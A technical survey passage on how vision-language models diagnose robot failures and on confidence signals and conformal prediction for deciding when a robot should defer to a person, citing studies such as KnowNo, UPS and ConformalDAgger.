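Pathak and Krishna tested no frontier models, and later results suggest that frontier models are much better at diagnosis. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) had people label 264 failed robot actions with what went wrong, such as a missed grasp or a collision. GPT-6 Astra chose the same label 80.7% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 72.7%. Four open models scored 32–43%, but training one of them on 12,844 labelled actions raised its accuracy from 33% to 74%.

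In *F4R* (2026), GPT-5.5 analysed 80 recordings of robot attempts using a tool for robot video. It identified both the stage where the attempt first failed and the underlying cause in 69 of them, and in 74 after a second try. The other six involved slight camera shifts or lighting changes.

These tasks were easier in some respects. A missed grasp is usually visible, while a weak grip or an object's weight may not be. Du and colleagues also told the models what the robot was trying to do with each action. Without this information, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy dropped to 25%, because it marked most actions as impossible to verify. This is some evidence that a stronger model's refusals depend on whether information is missing, whereas the six smaller models' refusals mostly did not.

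If a model correctly diagnosed 80.7% of the failures a robot actually meets, the decision rule would favour asking a person only when a question counted as less than about 1.1 repair attempts. If a question counted as 3 attempts, the robot should act on its own diagnosis unless a confidence signal could identify the fifth of cases the model gets wrong. Neither test of the stronger models measured confidence or let the models ask a person, so it isn't known whether they have such a signal.

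## Further tests of confidence signals on robot images

Pathak and Krishna's correlations between confidence and correctness came from a few dozen failures, so some could be due to chance. Larger tests on robot images also gave mixed results. In one, confidence was higher on right answers for two models and higher on wrong answers for a third.

### Predicting danger around mobile robots

Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested whether VLMs could detect when a moving robot was close to hitting someone or something. They used 34,912 frames from 25 recordings of robots driving indoors and through outdoor crowds. The model classified the situation in each frame as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The correct label depended mainly on the measured distance to the nearest person or obstacle.

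The models were Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no training for the task. They received 2 to 32 recent frames, alone or with the robot's speed and laser distance readings.

None of the models did well. With images alone, Qwen classified 71.7% to 73.4% of frames correctly, while always answering "safe" would have scored 71.6%. No version of any model recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419. Some of these errors may come from the definitions, because the prompt gave no distances. A person 55 cm away counted as unsafe in one set of recordings and only potentially unsafe in another.

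Farooq and colleagues measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the three answers. They calculated the highest probability, the gap between the top two, and two measures of how spread out the probabilities were. All four measures use the same three probabilities and gave similar results. The table shows how the highest probability correlated with correctness when the models received 24 or 26 frames.

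| Model | Images only, 24 frames | Images only, 26 frames | With sensor readings, 24 frames | With sensor readings, 26 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| LLaVA | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| InternVL | −0.03 | −0.50 | −0.13 | 0.11 |

Qwen's correlation was positive in all 32 settings. With images alone, it ranged from 0.29 to 0.35, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.7 if confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers. InternVL's confidence was nearly useless at first, became strongly misleading with two more frames, and became weakly useful again when sensor readings were added. The misleading correlation of −0.50 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.2, well below chance. A program could reverse the ranking, but only if someone had measured the correlation in exactly that setting.

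With images alone, Qwen was significantly better calibrated than both other models at 13 of the 16 history lengths. With sensor readings, it had no such lead at any length, but its confidence still correlated with correctness significantly more strongly than both other models' did at 12 of the 16 lengths.

Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they would be from the same number of independent frames. Farooq and colleagues treat the frame-level correlations as descriptive only. Most frames are also safe, so Qwen's correlation may largely reflect confident, correct "safe" answers in open space. It doesn't show that Qwen was less confident on the unsafe frames it missed, which would matter most for deciding when to call a person.

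InternVL gave warnings before more unsafe events than Qwen did, despite its unreliable confidence. Farooq and colleagues counted a "potentially unsafe" answer as a warning and checked whether one came before each of 86 unsafe events. In its best settings, InternVL gave a warning before 84 of them, compared with 78 for Qwen. Most of the warnings came too early, and no setting gave more than 19 at a useful time. A model that answers "potentially unsafe" very often will give a warning before almost every event, so a high count may just reflect many false alarms.

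### Asking a person which object is meant

A better confidence signal should let a person answer fewer questions for the same accuracy. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, come closest to measuring this on robot images. In their task, a VLM has to find the object that an instruction refers to, such as a bottle in a cluttered scene. The program can ask a simulated person about individual objects before it answers.

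Their signal comes from outside the VLM. They keep a set of labelled examples and look up the ones most similar to the new case, comparing the instructions, the images, and the match between image and text. An example's weight falls quickly with its distance on each of the three comparisons:

$$w = e^{-10\,(d_{\text{text}} + d_{\text{match}} + d_{\text{image}})}$$

An example with a distance of 0.05 on all three gets a weight of 0.22. At 0.2 on all three, the weight is about 90 times smaller.

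From the weighted examples, the program estimates how often such objects are the target and how often the VLM marks them correctly. Suppose that 20% of similar objects are targets, and that the VLM marks 80% of the targets and 10% of the other objects. If it marks the new object, the probability that the object is the target is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.67$$

A final step calibrates these probabilities on the labelled examples.

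For the test with questions, Zhang and colleagues used images from RoboRefIt, a dataset of cluttered scenes for robot grasping, and a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They compared these ways of choosing which objects to check:

- **Random.** The program picks objects at random.
- **Marked objects only.** The program checks the objects that the VLM marked as targets, so it can't recover a target that the VLM missed.
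- **Stated confidence.** The VLM rates from 0 to 1 how sure it is that each object matches, and the program checks the lowest-rated objects first.
- **KnowNo.** This method, from *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), keeps all sufficiently plausible answers and asks if more than one is left.
- **Lookup, by image.** The program ranks all the objects in an image by the lookup probability and checks the top five in order.
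- **Lookup, by object.** The program checks an object only if both "target" and "not the target" remain plausible.

Stated confidence did barely better than random checking, especially at finding all the targets. KnowNo quickly reached high precision (the objects it selected were usually right), but it found missed targets about as slowly as random checking. Both lookup versions beat all the other methods at every number of questions. The by-image version improved fastest with very few questions but levelled off because it can't find a target outside its top five. The by-object version eventually found more targets but needed slightly more questions.

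Zhang and colleagues present these results as curves without a table of values, so it's hard to express the questions saved as a percentage. At a given accuracy, the horizontal distance between two curves is the number of questions that the better signal saves.

The test may also have been unfair to the two weaker methods. The VLM's rating measures its confidence that an object is the target, so a rating near 0 means high confidence that the object is not the target. If the program really started with the lowest-rated objects, it first asked about those least likely to be the target according to the VLM. Starting with ratings near 0.5 would have been a fairer test of stated confidence. The KnowNo version also used stated confidence, whereas the original uses token probabilities. When fewer than five objects had a rating above 0, the program filled the remaining places at random, which partly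 accounts for the KnowNo version's similarity to random checking.

The lookup needs labels too. Zhang and colleagues found that it still worked with 3% of their labelled data, but that was still about 1,000 images. A hybrid preference scheme could build its lookup set from human labels it already collects, such as the first 250 in PrefVLM. It would find similar pairs of segments in that set and count how often the VLM had agreed with the person. Nobody seems to have tried this for robot comparisons, and 250 labels may be too few.

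Agreement over repeated answers was a stronger alternative to the lookup. On everyday photographs, Zhang and colleagues queried Qwen with several altered copies of each input. They measured ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On the harder of two test sets, agreement over three copies scored 0.746 and the lookup scored 0.716. Combining the lookup with agreement over five copies gave 0.818.

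They also tried the lookup on a real robot, which had to follow instructions such as "pick all medical objects" in ten scenes of seven objects each. A person answered its questions. When GPT-5.1 decided for itself when to ask, it failed in 29 of 70 trials, while three versions of the lookup system failed in 2 to 11. Two of these versions differed only in which model worded the questions. The version with Qwen failed 11 times and the one with GPT-5.1 failed twice, so a well-worded question may matter as much as good timing. Failure counts alone don't show that the lookup saved effort, since a robot can also avoid failures by asking more often.

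### When a model's scores contradict its comparisons

A VLM can judge two robot videos by comparing them directly or by scoring each one separately. If it gives the first video a 4 and the second a 3 but prefers the second in a direct comparison, at least one of its judgements is wrong. Such contradictions could be a convenient trigger for deferral, because detecting them requires no token probabilities or second model.

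Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, measured how often a model's scores contradict its pairwise comparisons. GPT-5 mini scored robot videos from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, then did the same with written answers to questions about the videos. In the resulting training data, the scores contradicted 20.15% of the comparisons. That figure seems inconsistent with their other counts. They removed every contradiction by changing 5,945 scores, and each score belongs to at most two comparisons, so the changes could have resolved contradictions in at most 13% of the 91,548 comparisons. The 20.15% may be an average over groups of videos rather than over comparisons.

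On a separate test set with human labels, Wang and colleagues measured both accuracy and consistency, combining the results for videos and written answers.

| Model | Comparisons that were right | Comparisons consistent with the scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained on GPT-5 mini's original labels | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained with corrected scores | 81.4% | 71.9% |
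| RoboReward-4B | 63.1% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 57.8% | 62.2% |

Consistency was only loosely related to accuracy. Training on corrected scores raised the 4B model's consistency by 7 percentage points but barely changed the accuracy of its comparisons. The untrained model was more consistent than RoboReward-4B but less accurate.

These figures don't show whether a contradiction predicts an error within one model, and Wang and colleagues didn't test that. Out of 1,000 comparisons, GPT-5 mini would get about 184 wrong and contradict its own scores on about 319. If a person relabelled all 319, they would find all 184 errors at best, and at least 135 of the labels they checked would already be right. If contradictions were unrelated to errors, they would find only about 59. The test set already has human labels, so counting the errors among the contradictions would give the actual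 figure.

There are two reasons to expect a result well below the best case. First, when a score and a comparison conflict, the score is more likely to be wrong. On 1,000 test items, the trained 4B model's comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.55 with human judgements, compared with 0.42 for its scores. Many contradictions would therefore come from a bad score rather than a bad preference label. Second, close pairs are likely to get the same score on a five-point scale, and equal scores never count as a contradiction under the definition used for the training data. The check would then miss many of the pairs on which VLMs make the most mistakes.

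Wang and colleagues used the contradictions to correct scores without asking a person. Their method keeps the comparisons and changes the scores as little as possible to fit them. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, but their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The method averages the two out-of-order scores to 2.5 and rounds up, giving 1, 3, 3 and 5. This removes every contradiction, but if a comparison was wrong, it changes a correct score to match the error.

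Human experts reviewed comparisons that contradicted each other, such as when A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, and relabelled 2,412 comparisons (2.6%). After these corrections, the trained reward model's overall result fell from 77.1 to 75.5 with the original scores and from 78.0 to 77.5 with the corrected scores. The corrected comparisons also moved to a different stage of training, so the drop doesn't prove that the new labels were worse.

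### Stated confidence and the reasoning before it

In all of these tests, a model's stated confidence would be easier to trust if it depended on what the model had perceived and inferred. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* that it barely does. They used no robot data, and most of their ten benchmarks contain mathematics problems with diagrams.

Introducing one error into a correct image description, chain of reasoning or answer lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence by an average of only about 6 points out of 100, and the 8B model's by about 8. Hiding the model's own reasoning lowered confidence by only 4 points for the 4B model and 8 for the 8B model. When the 4B model wrote something like "wait, let me recheck", its confidence changed by 2 points or less in 78.5% of cases.

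Confidence can still be a good guide to which answers are wrong without depending on the reasoning, for example if the model reports lower confidence on the kinds of question it usually gets wrong. After calibration training, the 4B model's average AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.76 and its calibration error fell from 0.43 to 0.12, but hiding its reasoning now slightly raised its average confidence.

The improvement didn't carry over to more general image questions. On two benchmarks of such questions, AUROC went from 0.695 to 0.707 and from 0.624 to 0.614, and calibration error got slightly worse on both. Anyone using a model trained this way to label robot images would therefore need to measure its AUROC again on those images.

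### Error against the share deferred

The most useful result for planning a hybrid scheme would be a curve showing how many wrong labels remain as a larger share of cases is sent to people. None of the robot-video studies described so far includes such a curve for preference or success labels, and one may not have been published.

The nearest match, *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners* by Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2024), uses single images. They collected 142 images from five robot tasks, about half showing failures, and had LLaVA, an early open-weight VLM, judge whether the robot had completed its last step. They then removed a growing share of the answers, starting with the most uncertain, and plotted the accuracy of the rest.

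When Zheng and colleagues measured uncertainty by token probability or entropy, accuracy rose as they left out more of the uncertain answers. Stated confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. The curves are imprecise because there are so few images. With half the answers left out, 71 remain, so a measured accuracy of 80% could plausibly reflect a true accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Zheng and colleagues also had a real robot arm ask a person whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold. They report that this made failure detection more accurate and helped the robot complete more tasks.

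The data for a curve on robot video already exists. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter VLM to judge whether a robot had succeeded, using ten frames plus final views from any other cameras. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to "true" rather than "false".

| Test videos | Number | Balanced accuracy | AUROC for success against failure | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
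| A robot model used in training | 268 | 95.2% | 0.993 | 0.032 |
| Labs and robots not used in training | 459 | 78.2% | 0.890 | 0.148 |

On the unfamiliar labs and robots, RoboJev's probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on average, so a threshold chosen on familiar videos would defer the wrong number of cases. The AUROC fell less, but it measures the chance that a successful attempt gets a higher success probability than a failed one, not whether the model is less confident when it is wrong. If a model gave every success 90%, half the failures 80% and the other half 40%, its AUROC would be a perfect 1. But it would be 80% confident when it mistook failures for successes and only 60% confident when it judged failures correctly.

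Chen published 20,628 predictions from RoboJev and other models, with the correct labels. Someone could draw the missing curve by sorting each model's predictions by their distance from 50%, removing the closest ones first and counting the errors left.

A curve drawn from these labels would still make deferral look better than it is, because Chen's accuracy figures leave out videos that a person couldn't judge. One person labelled 200 videos from public datasets, and the outcome was unclear in 65 of them. If a scheme deferred unclear videos like these, people would spend time on them without producing a label.

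## Uncertainty-aware policy steering: calibrating when to call a human

A deferral threshold chosen on familiar robot videos can be badly wrong on unfamiliar ones. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold from labelled examples and limits how often the right answer will be missed. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses it to determine when a working robot should call a person.

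Uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS) judges a robot's candidate actions while the robot is in use, rather than labelling comparisons for training. A VLM compares the imagined outcomes of several actions with the user's instruction, then the robot acts, asks a question or requests that a person take over. In 40 trials with a real robot arm putting a cup in a bin, the full system succeeded 85% of the time. Its method of setting a threshold could also work for preference labels, but it would need fresh human labels whenever the robot's behaviour changed.

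### From candidate actions to a multiple-choice question

At each stage of a task, such as grasping the cup, the program works as follows:

1. The robot's policy proposes ten action sequences.
2. A world model, a network that predicts future camera images, imagines the outcome of each sequence.
3. Gemini 3 Flash describes each outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot places the cup in the left bin".
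4. The program merges descriptions with the same meaning and lists the rest as options, followed by "none of the above".
5. Gemini 2.0 Flash gives each option a probability of being what the user wants.
6. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a cutoff.

The policy plans only a short movement at a time, and most outcomes look alike after just one. The program therefore feeds the last imagined image back to the policy, which plans the next movement from there, and repeats this until it has imagined the whole stage.

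The options that remain determine the response.

| Options kept | Response |
|---|---|
| One action | The robot carries it out |
| Two or more options | The robot asks the user a question, adds the answer to the instruction and checks the options again |
| Only "none of the above" | The robot asks a person to take over and correct its movements |

A person can answer a question such as "Left bin or right bin?" in a few words. An intervention takes more effort because someone has to steer the arm with a hand controller, but the robot can also learn from it. Yuan and colleagues train a small extra network on the differences between the person's movements and the policy's. Later, half of the ten candidate sequences can include the network's corrections.

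Asking for the wrong kind of help wastes the user's time. If the robot can't reach the left bin, asking which bin the user prefers won't fix the problem. If it can reach both bins, the user doesn't need to take over the controls.

### How conformal prediction sets the cutoff

Conformal prediction starts with a calibration set, a collection of situations for which people have marked the correct option. The program gives each situation a score:

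$$\text{score} = 1 - \text{probability the VLM gave to the correct option}$$

A high score means that the VLM thought the correct answer unlikely. Suppose there are nine calibration situations with these scores, from lowest to highest:

0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.80

To keep the correct option at least 80% of the time, the program multiplies 0.80 by one more than the number of situations, which gives 8, and takes the eighth-lowest score, 0.55. It then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.55, or 45%.

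| New situation | Left bin | Right bin | None | Options kept | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear instruction | 90% | 6% | 4% | Left | Act |
| Unclear instruction | 48% | 47% | 5% | Left and right | Ask a question |
| No suitable action | 8% | 7% | 85% | None of the above | Request an intervention |
| Probability spread out | 40% | 35% | 25% | No options | Not covered by the three rules |

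The guarantee comes from ranking. If the new situation is a random draw from the same source as the nine calibration situations, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked. The chance that it is no higher than the eighth-lowest calibration score, so that the program keeps the correct option, is therefore at least 80%. This holds even if the VLM's probabilities are poorly calibrated. However, the guarantee doesn't identify the cases in which the program drops the correct option. If the user wants the right-hand bin and the VLM gives the left-hand one 92%, the robot uses the left-hand bin without asking.

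### What UPS changes from KnowNo

In 2023, *Robots That Ask For Help* introduced conformal prediction to language-based robot planning with a method called KnowNo. A language model wrote four possible next steps, and the program added "an option not listed here". Conformal prediction then narrowed the options, using the model's token probabilities as scores. The robot acted if one option remained and otherwise asked a person.

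KnowNo assumed the robot could carry out any step the person chose. In UPS, the options describe what the robot's policy is likely to do, so "none of the above" can reveal that the robot lacks the necessary skill.

UPS also differs from KnowNo when several options are correct. If the user says "put the cup in a bin", both bins fit the instruction. KnowNo bases the score on the correct option with the highest probability, which guarantees that at least one correct option remains. UPS uses the one with the lowest probability, so that all the correct options remain and the robot asks which one the user prefers. If the VLM gives the two bins 60% and 35%, the score is 0.40 under KnowNo's rule and 0.65 under UPS's. The higher score lowers the probability cutoff, so more options remain and the robot asks more questions.

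Both systems calibrate on whole sequences because the stages of a task aren't independent examples. A grasp affects where the cup is when the robot tries to place it. Each task counts as one example, scored by its worst stage. If the correct option gets 90% at the grasping stage and 50% at the placing stage, the score is 0.50. The sequence-level guarantee covers both stages together, whereas separate 85% guarantees could leave both right only 70% of the time.

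### Making the VLM consider what the user might mean

A VLM that scores the options directly tends to be overconfident. Yuan and colleagues have it list what the user might want, estimate the probability of each intention θ, and then score the options y for each intention in turn. The program combines the answers:

$$P(y) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

Suppose the instruction is "put the cup in a bin", but all ten action sequences end at the right bin, so the only options are "right bin" and "none of the above". A VLM asked directly would probably choose "right bin" with high confidence. With the two-step method, the VLM might first give each bin a 50% chance of being the one the user wants. If it then gives "right bin" 95% when the user wants the right bin and 5% when the user wants the left, the average is 50%. Both options remain, so the robot asks the user. If the user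 wants the left bin, the next check should leave only "none of the above", and a person takes over.

The VLM writes these probabilities as numbers in its answer. When Yuan and colleagues used token probabilities instead, the results were worse because the token probabilities often favoured particular options. In the earlier tests on degraded images, however, token probability was far better than stated confidence. Yuan and colleagues measured coverage (how often the correct options remained) and the number of questions, but not error ranking. The contrast still suggests that the best signal depends on the prompt and the task as well as the model.

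### Tasks and calibration

The experiments used three tasks:

- **Cup.** A real arm picks up a cup and places it in a bin marked "clean" or "dirty".
- **Block.** The same arm inserts a table leg into one of two holes.
- **Nut.** A simulated arm places a square nut on a peg with its handle facing left or right.

Each task had 80 calibration scenarios and 40 test scenarios, half with clear instructions and half with ambiguous ones. People had to label the correct options at every stage, so calibration required 160 sets of labels for each two-stage task (cup and nut) and 240 for the three-stage block task. The program also had to carry out a correct action after each stage to produce the starting point for the next. Yuan and colleagues don't report how long this took. In the KnowNo experiments, labelling 400 examples took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for multi-step tasks.

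The target coverage was 85%. With 80 scenarios, the cutoff comes from the 69th-lowest score, or the 12th-highest. Nearly all of the high scores came from ambiguous scenarios, because two correct options can't both have a probability above 50%. All but three of the ambiguous scores were between 0.5 and 0.7, so the probability cutoff must have been between 30% and 50%.

UPS reached the 85% target on all three tasks with fewer unnecessary questions than the alternatives. The ideal was to keep two options for ambiguous instructions and one otherwise. When the VLM instead reasoned step by step before scoring the options, it treated almost every instruction as ambiguous, and the robot asked nearly every time. A method that added options until their combined probability reached 85% also asked too many questions about clear instructions.

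These coverage figures are imprecise. If 34 of 40 test scenarios meet the target, the true rate could plausibly be from 71% to 93%. Coverage in cases where the robot had no suitable action is estimated from only about five or six scenarios per task. For the real-robot tasks, the test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, although the robot's proposed actions were new.

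### Success and human effort

In the main comparison, Forewarn uses a VLM to choose among imagined outcomes but doesn't calibrate it. With HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when necessary. With EnsembleDAgger, the robot asks for an intervention when several copies of the policy disagree. The table shows success rates for the cup and nut tasks, each from 20 trials.

| Method | Cup, clear | Cup, ambiguous | Nut, clear | Nut, ambiguous |
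|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 35% | 35% | 45% | 25% |
| EnsembleDAgger, after training | 40% | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| HG-DAgger, after training | 50% | 55% | 60% | 45% |
| Forewarn | 80% | 50% | 65% | 0% |
| UPS, questions only | 85% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| UPS, after training | 90% | 80% | 70% | 65% |

Calibration helped mainly with ambiguous instructions. On the cup task, UPS with questions succeeded in three more trials than Forewarn when the instructions were ambiguous, but only one more when they were clear. The largest gap was on the nut task with ambiguous instructions, partly because Forewarn rejected every proposed action in 17 of 20 trials, even though at least one would have worked in 12 of those.

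Training on interventions doesn't explain most of UPS's lead over the two DAgger methods. On the cup task, training added 5 and 15 percentage points for UPS and 15 and 20 for HG-DAgger. UPS started much higher because it could choose among actions and ask questions, so it had less room to improve. On the block task, Yuan and colleagues report that training raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 points, but that overall success was slightly below the 85% target.

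The guarantee covers correct responses rather than task success, and asking for help is correct when no action would work. By this measure, UPS responded correctly in 90% of cup trials before training and 85% after. On the nut task, it did so in 80% before and 82.5% after. With 40 trials, these rates are consistent with the target. However, the guarantee assumes that the imagined outcomes and their descriptions are accurate, and the world model had trouble predicting precise contact.

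People also spent less time controlling the robot with UPS. The table shows the average share of each attempt during which a person intervened.

| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Nut | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

These figures count each question as a single robot step, so questions add almost nothing to them. Suppose an attempt lasts 300 steps at ten steps a second, and half the attempts involve a question that takes five seconds to answer. Answering would take another 8% of the time, raising UPS's figure for the cup to about 14%, above HG-DAgger's 10%. But HG-DAgger needs someone to watch the robot constantly, and the table leaves that time out too. A fairer comparison would weight questions, interventions and watching separately, as in the cost rule for failure diagnosis.

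### What an average guarantee leaves out

An 85% guarantee can hold even if the robot fails on every instruction of one kind. Suppose only 8 of the 80 calibration scenarios were ambiguous, and all the clear ones had scores below 0.5. The 69th-lowest score would then also be below 0.5, so the cutoff would be above 50%. Two options can't both reach a cutoff that high, so the robot would never ask which bin the user meant. Coverage could be zero for ambiguous instructions and still average 90% overall.

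Calibration sets also differ by chance. The standard guarantee averages over all possible calibration sets, but a robot uses only one. With 80 scenarios and a target of 85%, about one calibration set in a hundred would give a true coverage below 75%. KnowNo allows for this by setting a higher target. Being 99% sure of at least 85% coverage requires a target of about 89% with 400 scenarios or 94% with 80. Yuan and colleagues write that they use this stricter guarantee, but their published formula for the cutoff is the standard one.

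The guarantee also counts errors as a share of all cases, including those sent to a person. On SPEAR's closest pairs of frames, the VLMs answered 24 out of every 100 and got 9 of those wrong. If a person correctly labelled the other 76, a 90% guarantee would hold, even though more than a third of the VLMs' own labels were wrong. Limiting errors among the VLMs' own labels requires a different guarantee.

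### A poor signal leads to more questions

Conformal prediction can meet its target with a bad confidence signal, but only by requesting human help more often. In a kitchen task, KnowNo reached a planning success rate of 87% with both PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. It requested help in 67% of trials with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards some answer letters.

Conformal prediction with an uninformative confidence signal can require more human labels than choosing comparisons at random. The VLM from the first section gets 80% of 1,000 comparisons right and gives every answer 80% confidence. To reach 90% coverage, conformal prediction needs a cutoff low enough to include the other answer, which always has a probability of 20%. Both answers then remain for every pair, so a person has to label all 1,000. If the person is always right, labelling a random 500 would meet the same 90% target,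 and with a perfect signal, labelling 100 would be enough.

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) found a similar problem with a real robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns images and an instruction directly into movements. They set a conformal threshold on the average uncertainty of the model's output, aiming to miss at most 20% of the steps at which the robot needed help. The robot missed about 18%, but about two thirds of its requests for help were unnecessary. The published rates imply that it asked for help at roughly 69% of steps, although it needed help at only about 27%.

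A small network trained on how the uncertainty varied across each movement missed slightly more of those steps, about 22%. It requested human help at roughly 27% of steps, and only a fifth of those requests were unnecessary. It had no formal guarantee but would have been far less annoying to work with.

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) compared several signals in simulation. Their robot looked up similar expert demonstrations before each movement, and a separately trained policy acted as the expert when the robot asked for help. The table shows averages over four groups of tasks. The last three signals had thresholds calibrated for the same target success rates.

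| When the robot asks | Steps with a request | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 62.8% |
| At random | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| When the demonstrations look different from the current scene | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| When the policy's action probabilities are spread out | 59.1% | 70.2% |
| When a trained network predicts a large error | 49.0% | 72.0% |

The trained network had the highest success rate, and its request rate was about ten percentage points lower than those of the other two calibrated signals. Calibration didn't always meet the target. On one group of tasks, the signal based on visual similarity reached only 72.6% instead of 80%. This gap is too large to be due to chance in the test runs, so the calibration runs may not have been representative.

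### When the robot's behaviour changes

The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same source as the calibration set, and training a robot breaks this condition. As the robot improves, the VLM has to compare more pairs of similar images, on which VLMs were much less accurate in the SPEAR tests. A cutoff based on early pairs could therefore let through far too many errors later.

The human answers also affect which pairs come next, because the policy learns from them through the reward model. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proved that conformal guarantees can in principle extend to feedback loops like this. But the fully general method takes far too much computation to use, so each application needs its own practical version.

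UPS recalibrates after the robot has trained on the interventions. Liu and colleagues also recalibrate when they add expert corrections to the robot's store of demonstrations. The policy's network stays fixed, but the new demonstrations change its actions, so the old threshold loses its guarantee. In each round, Liu and colleagues test ten thresholds on fresh simulated attempts. Each threshold needs its own attempts because a robot that asks for help at different moments ends up in different situations. On a real robot, these attempts would take robot time and expert help.

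Another approach adjusts the threshold after each human answer. In ConformalDAgger, which Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) present in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, the threshold q changes whenever a person provides the correct action:

$$q_{\text{new}} = q + \frac{\gamma}{p}\,(\text{error} - \alpha)$$

Here γ is the step size, p is the chance of getting a human answer at that moment, and α is the target error rate. The error is 1 if the correct answer was outside the range the program considered plausible, and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and p = 0.5, a miss raises q by 0.018 and a success lowers it by 0.002. A higher q widens the range and makes the robot ask more often.

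The method's guarantee holds only in the long run, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robot runs are finite. For preference labels, the method would also need to give every pair a known, nonzero chance of being checked, including pairs the VLM labels confidently. Otherwise, the program would get no feedback on confident mistakes.

Reweighting old calibration data could reduce the need for new labels. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to old examples that the new policy is more likely to produce, and limits how far the new policy can move from a safe old one. But the weights could become extreme for robot segments. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each action in a 50-step segment, that segment's weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A few old segments could then determine the threshold.

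### The price of recalibrating preference labels

With two segments to choose from, conformal prediction reduces to a confidence threshold. If the chosen calibration score is at least 0.5, the program keeps the VLM's label when the VLM's confidence is above that score and otherwise sends the pair to a person. With a score of 0.7, for example, it keeps labels given with more than 70% confidence.

Comparisons where neither segment is better would need KnowNo's scoring rule. Either label is harmless in a tie, so the prediction set only has to keep one of them. UPS's rule is designed to keep both, so it would send ties to a person who can't break them.

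The number of calibration labels depends mainly on how often the program recalibrates. A ROVED run with 1,000 human labels takes at least 24 rounds to use them up. The table shows how many calibration labels such a run would need if each calibration used as many examples as UPS or KnowNo does.

| Recalibration | 80 labels each time | 400 labels each time |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 80 | 400 |
| Every six rounds | 320 | 1,600 |
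| Every round | 1,920 | 9,600 |

Recalibrating every round would take more labels than the whole budget, even with the smaller set of 80. At DAPPER's 7 seconds per answer, the 1,920 labels would take 3.7 hours. Recalibrating every six rounds would take 37 minutes in total, but the guarantee would weaken between recalibrations as the robot changed.

The calibration labels could also train the reward model, but they have to come from random pairs, so they would correct fewer mistakes than targeted labels. In the example from the first section, each random human label removed 0.15 errors on average, compared with 0.55 for labels chosen using a useful signal. If those rates applied here, using 320 labels for calibration would leave about 128 more errors than using them all for targeted deferral.

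People's mistakes and indecision would also affect the calibration. The guarantee assumes their answers are correct, so if they mislabel close pairs, it becomes a guarantee of agreement with those mistakes. Dropping the pairs they leave undecided would produce a threshold that applies only to pairs people can judge, but the VLM would still label the others.
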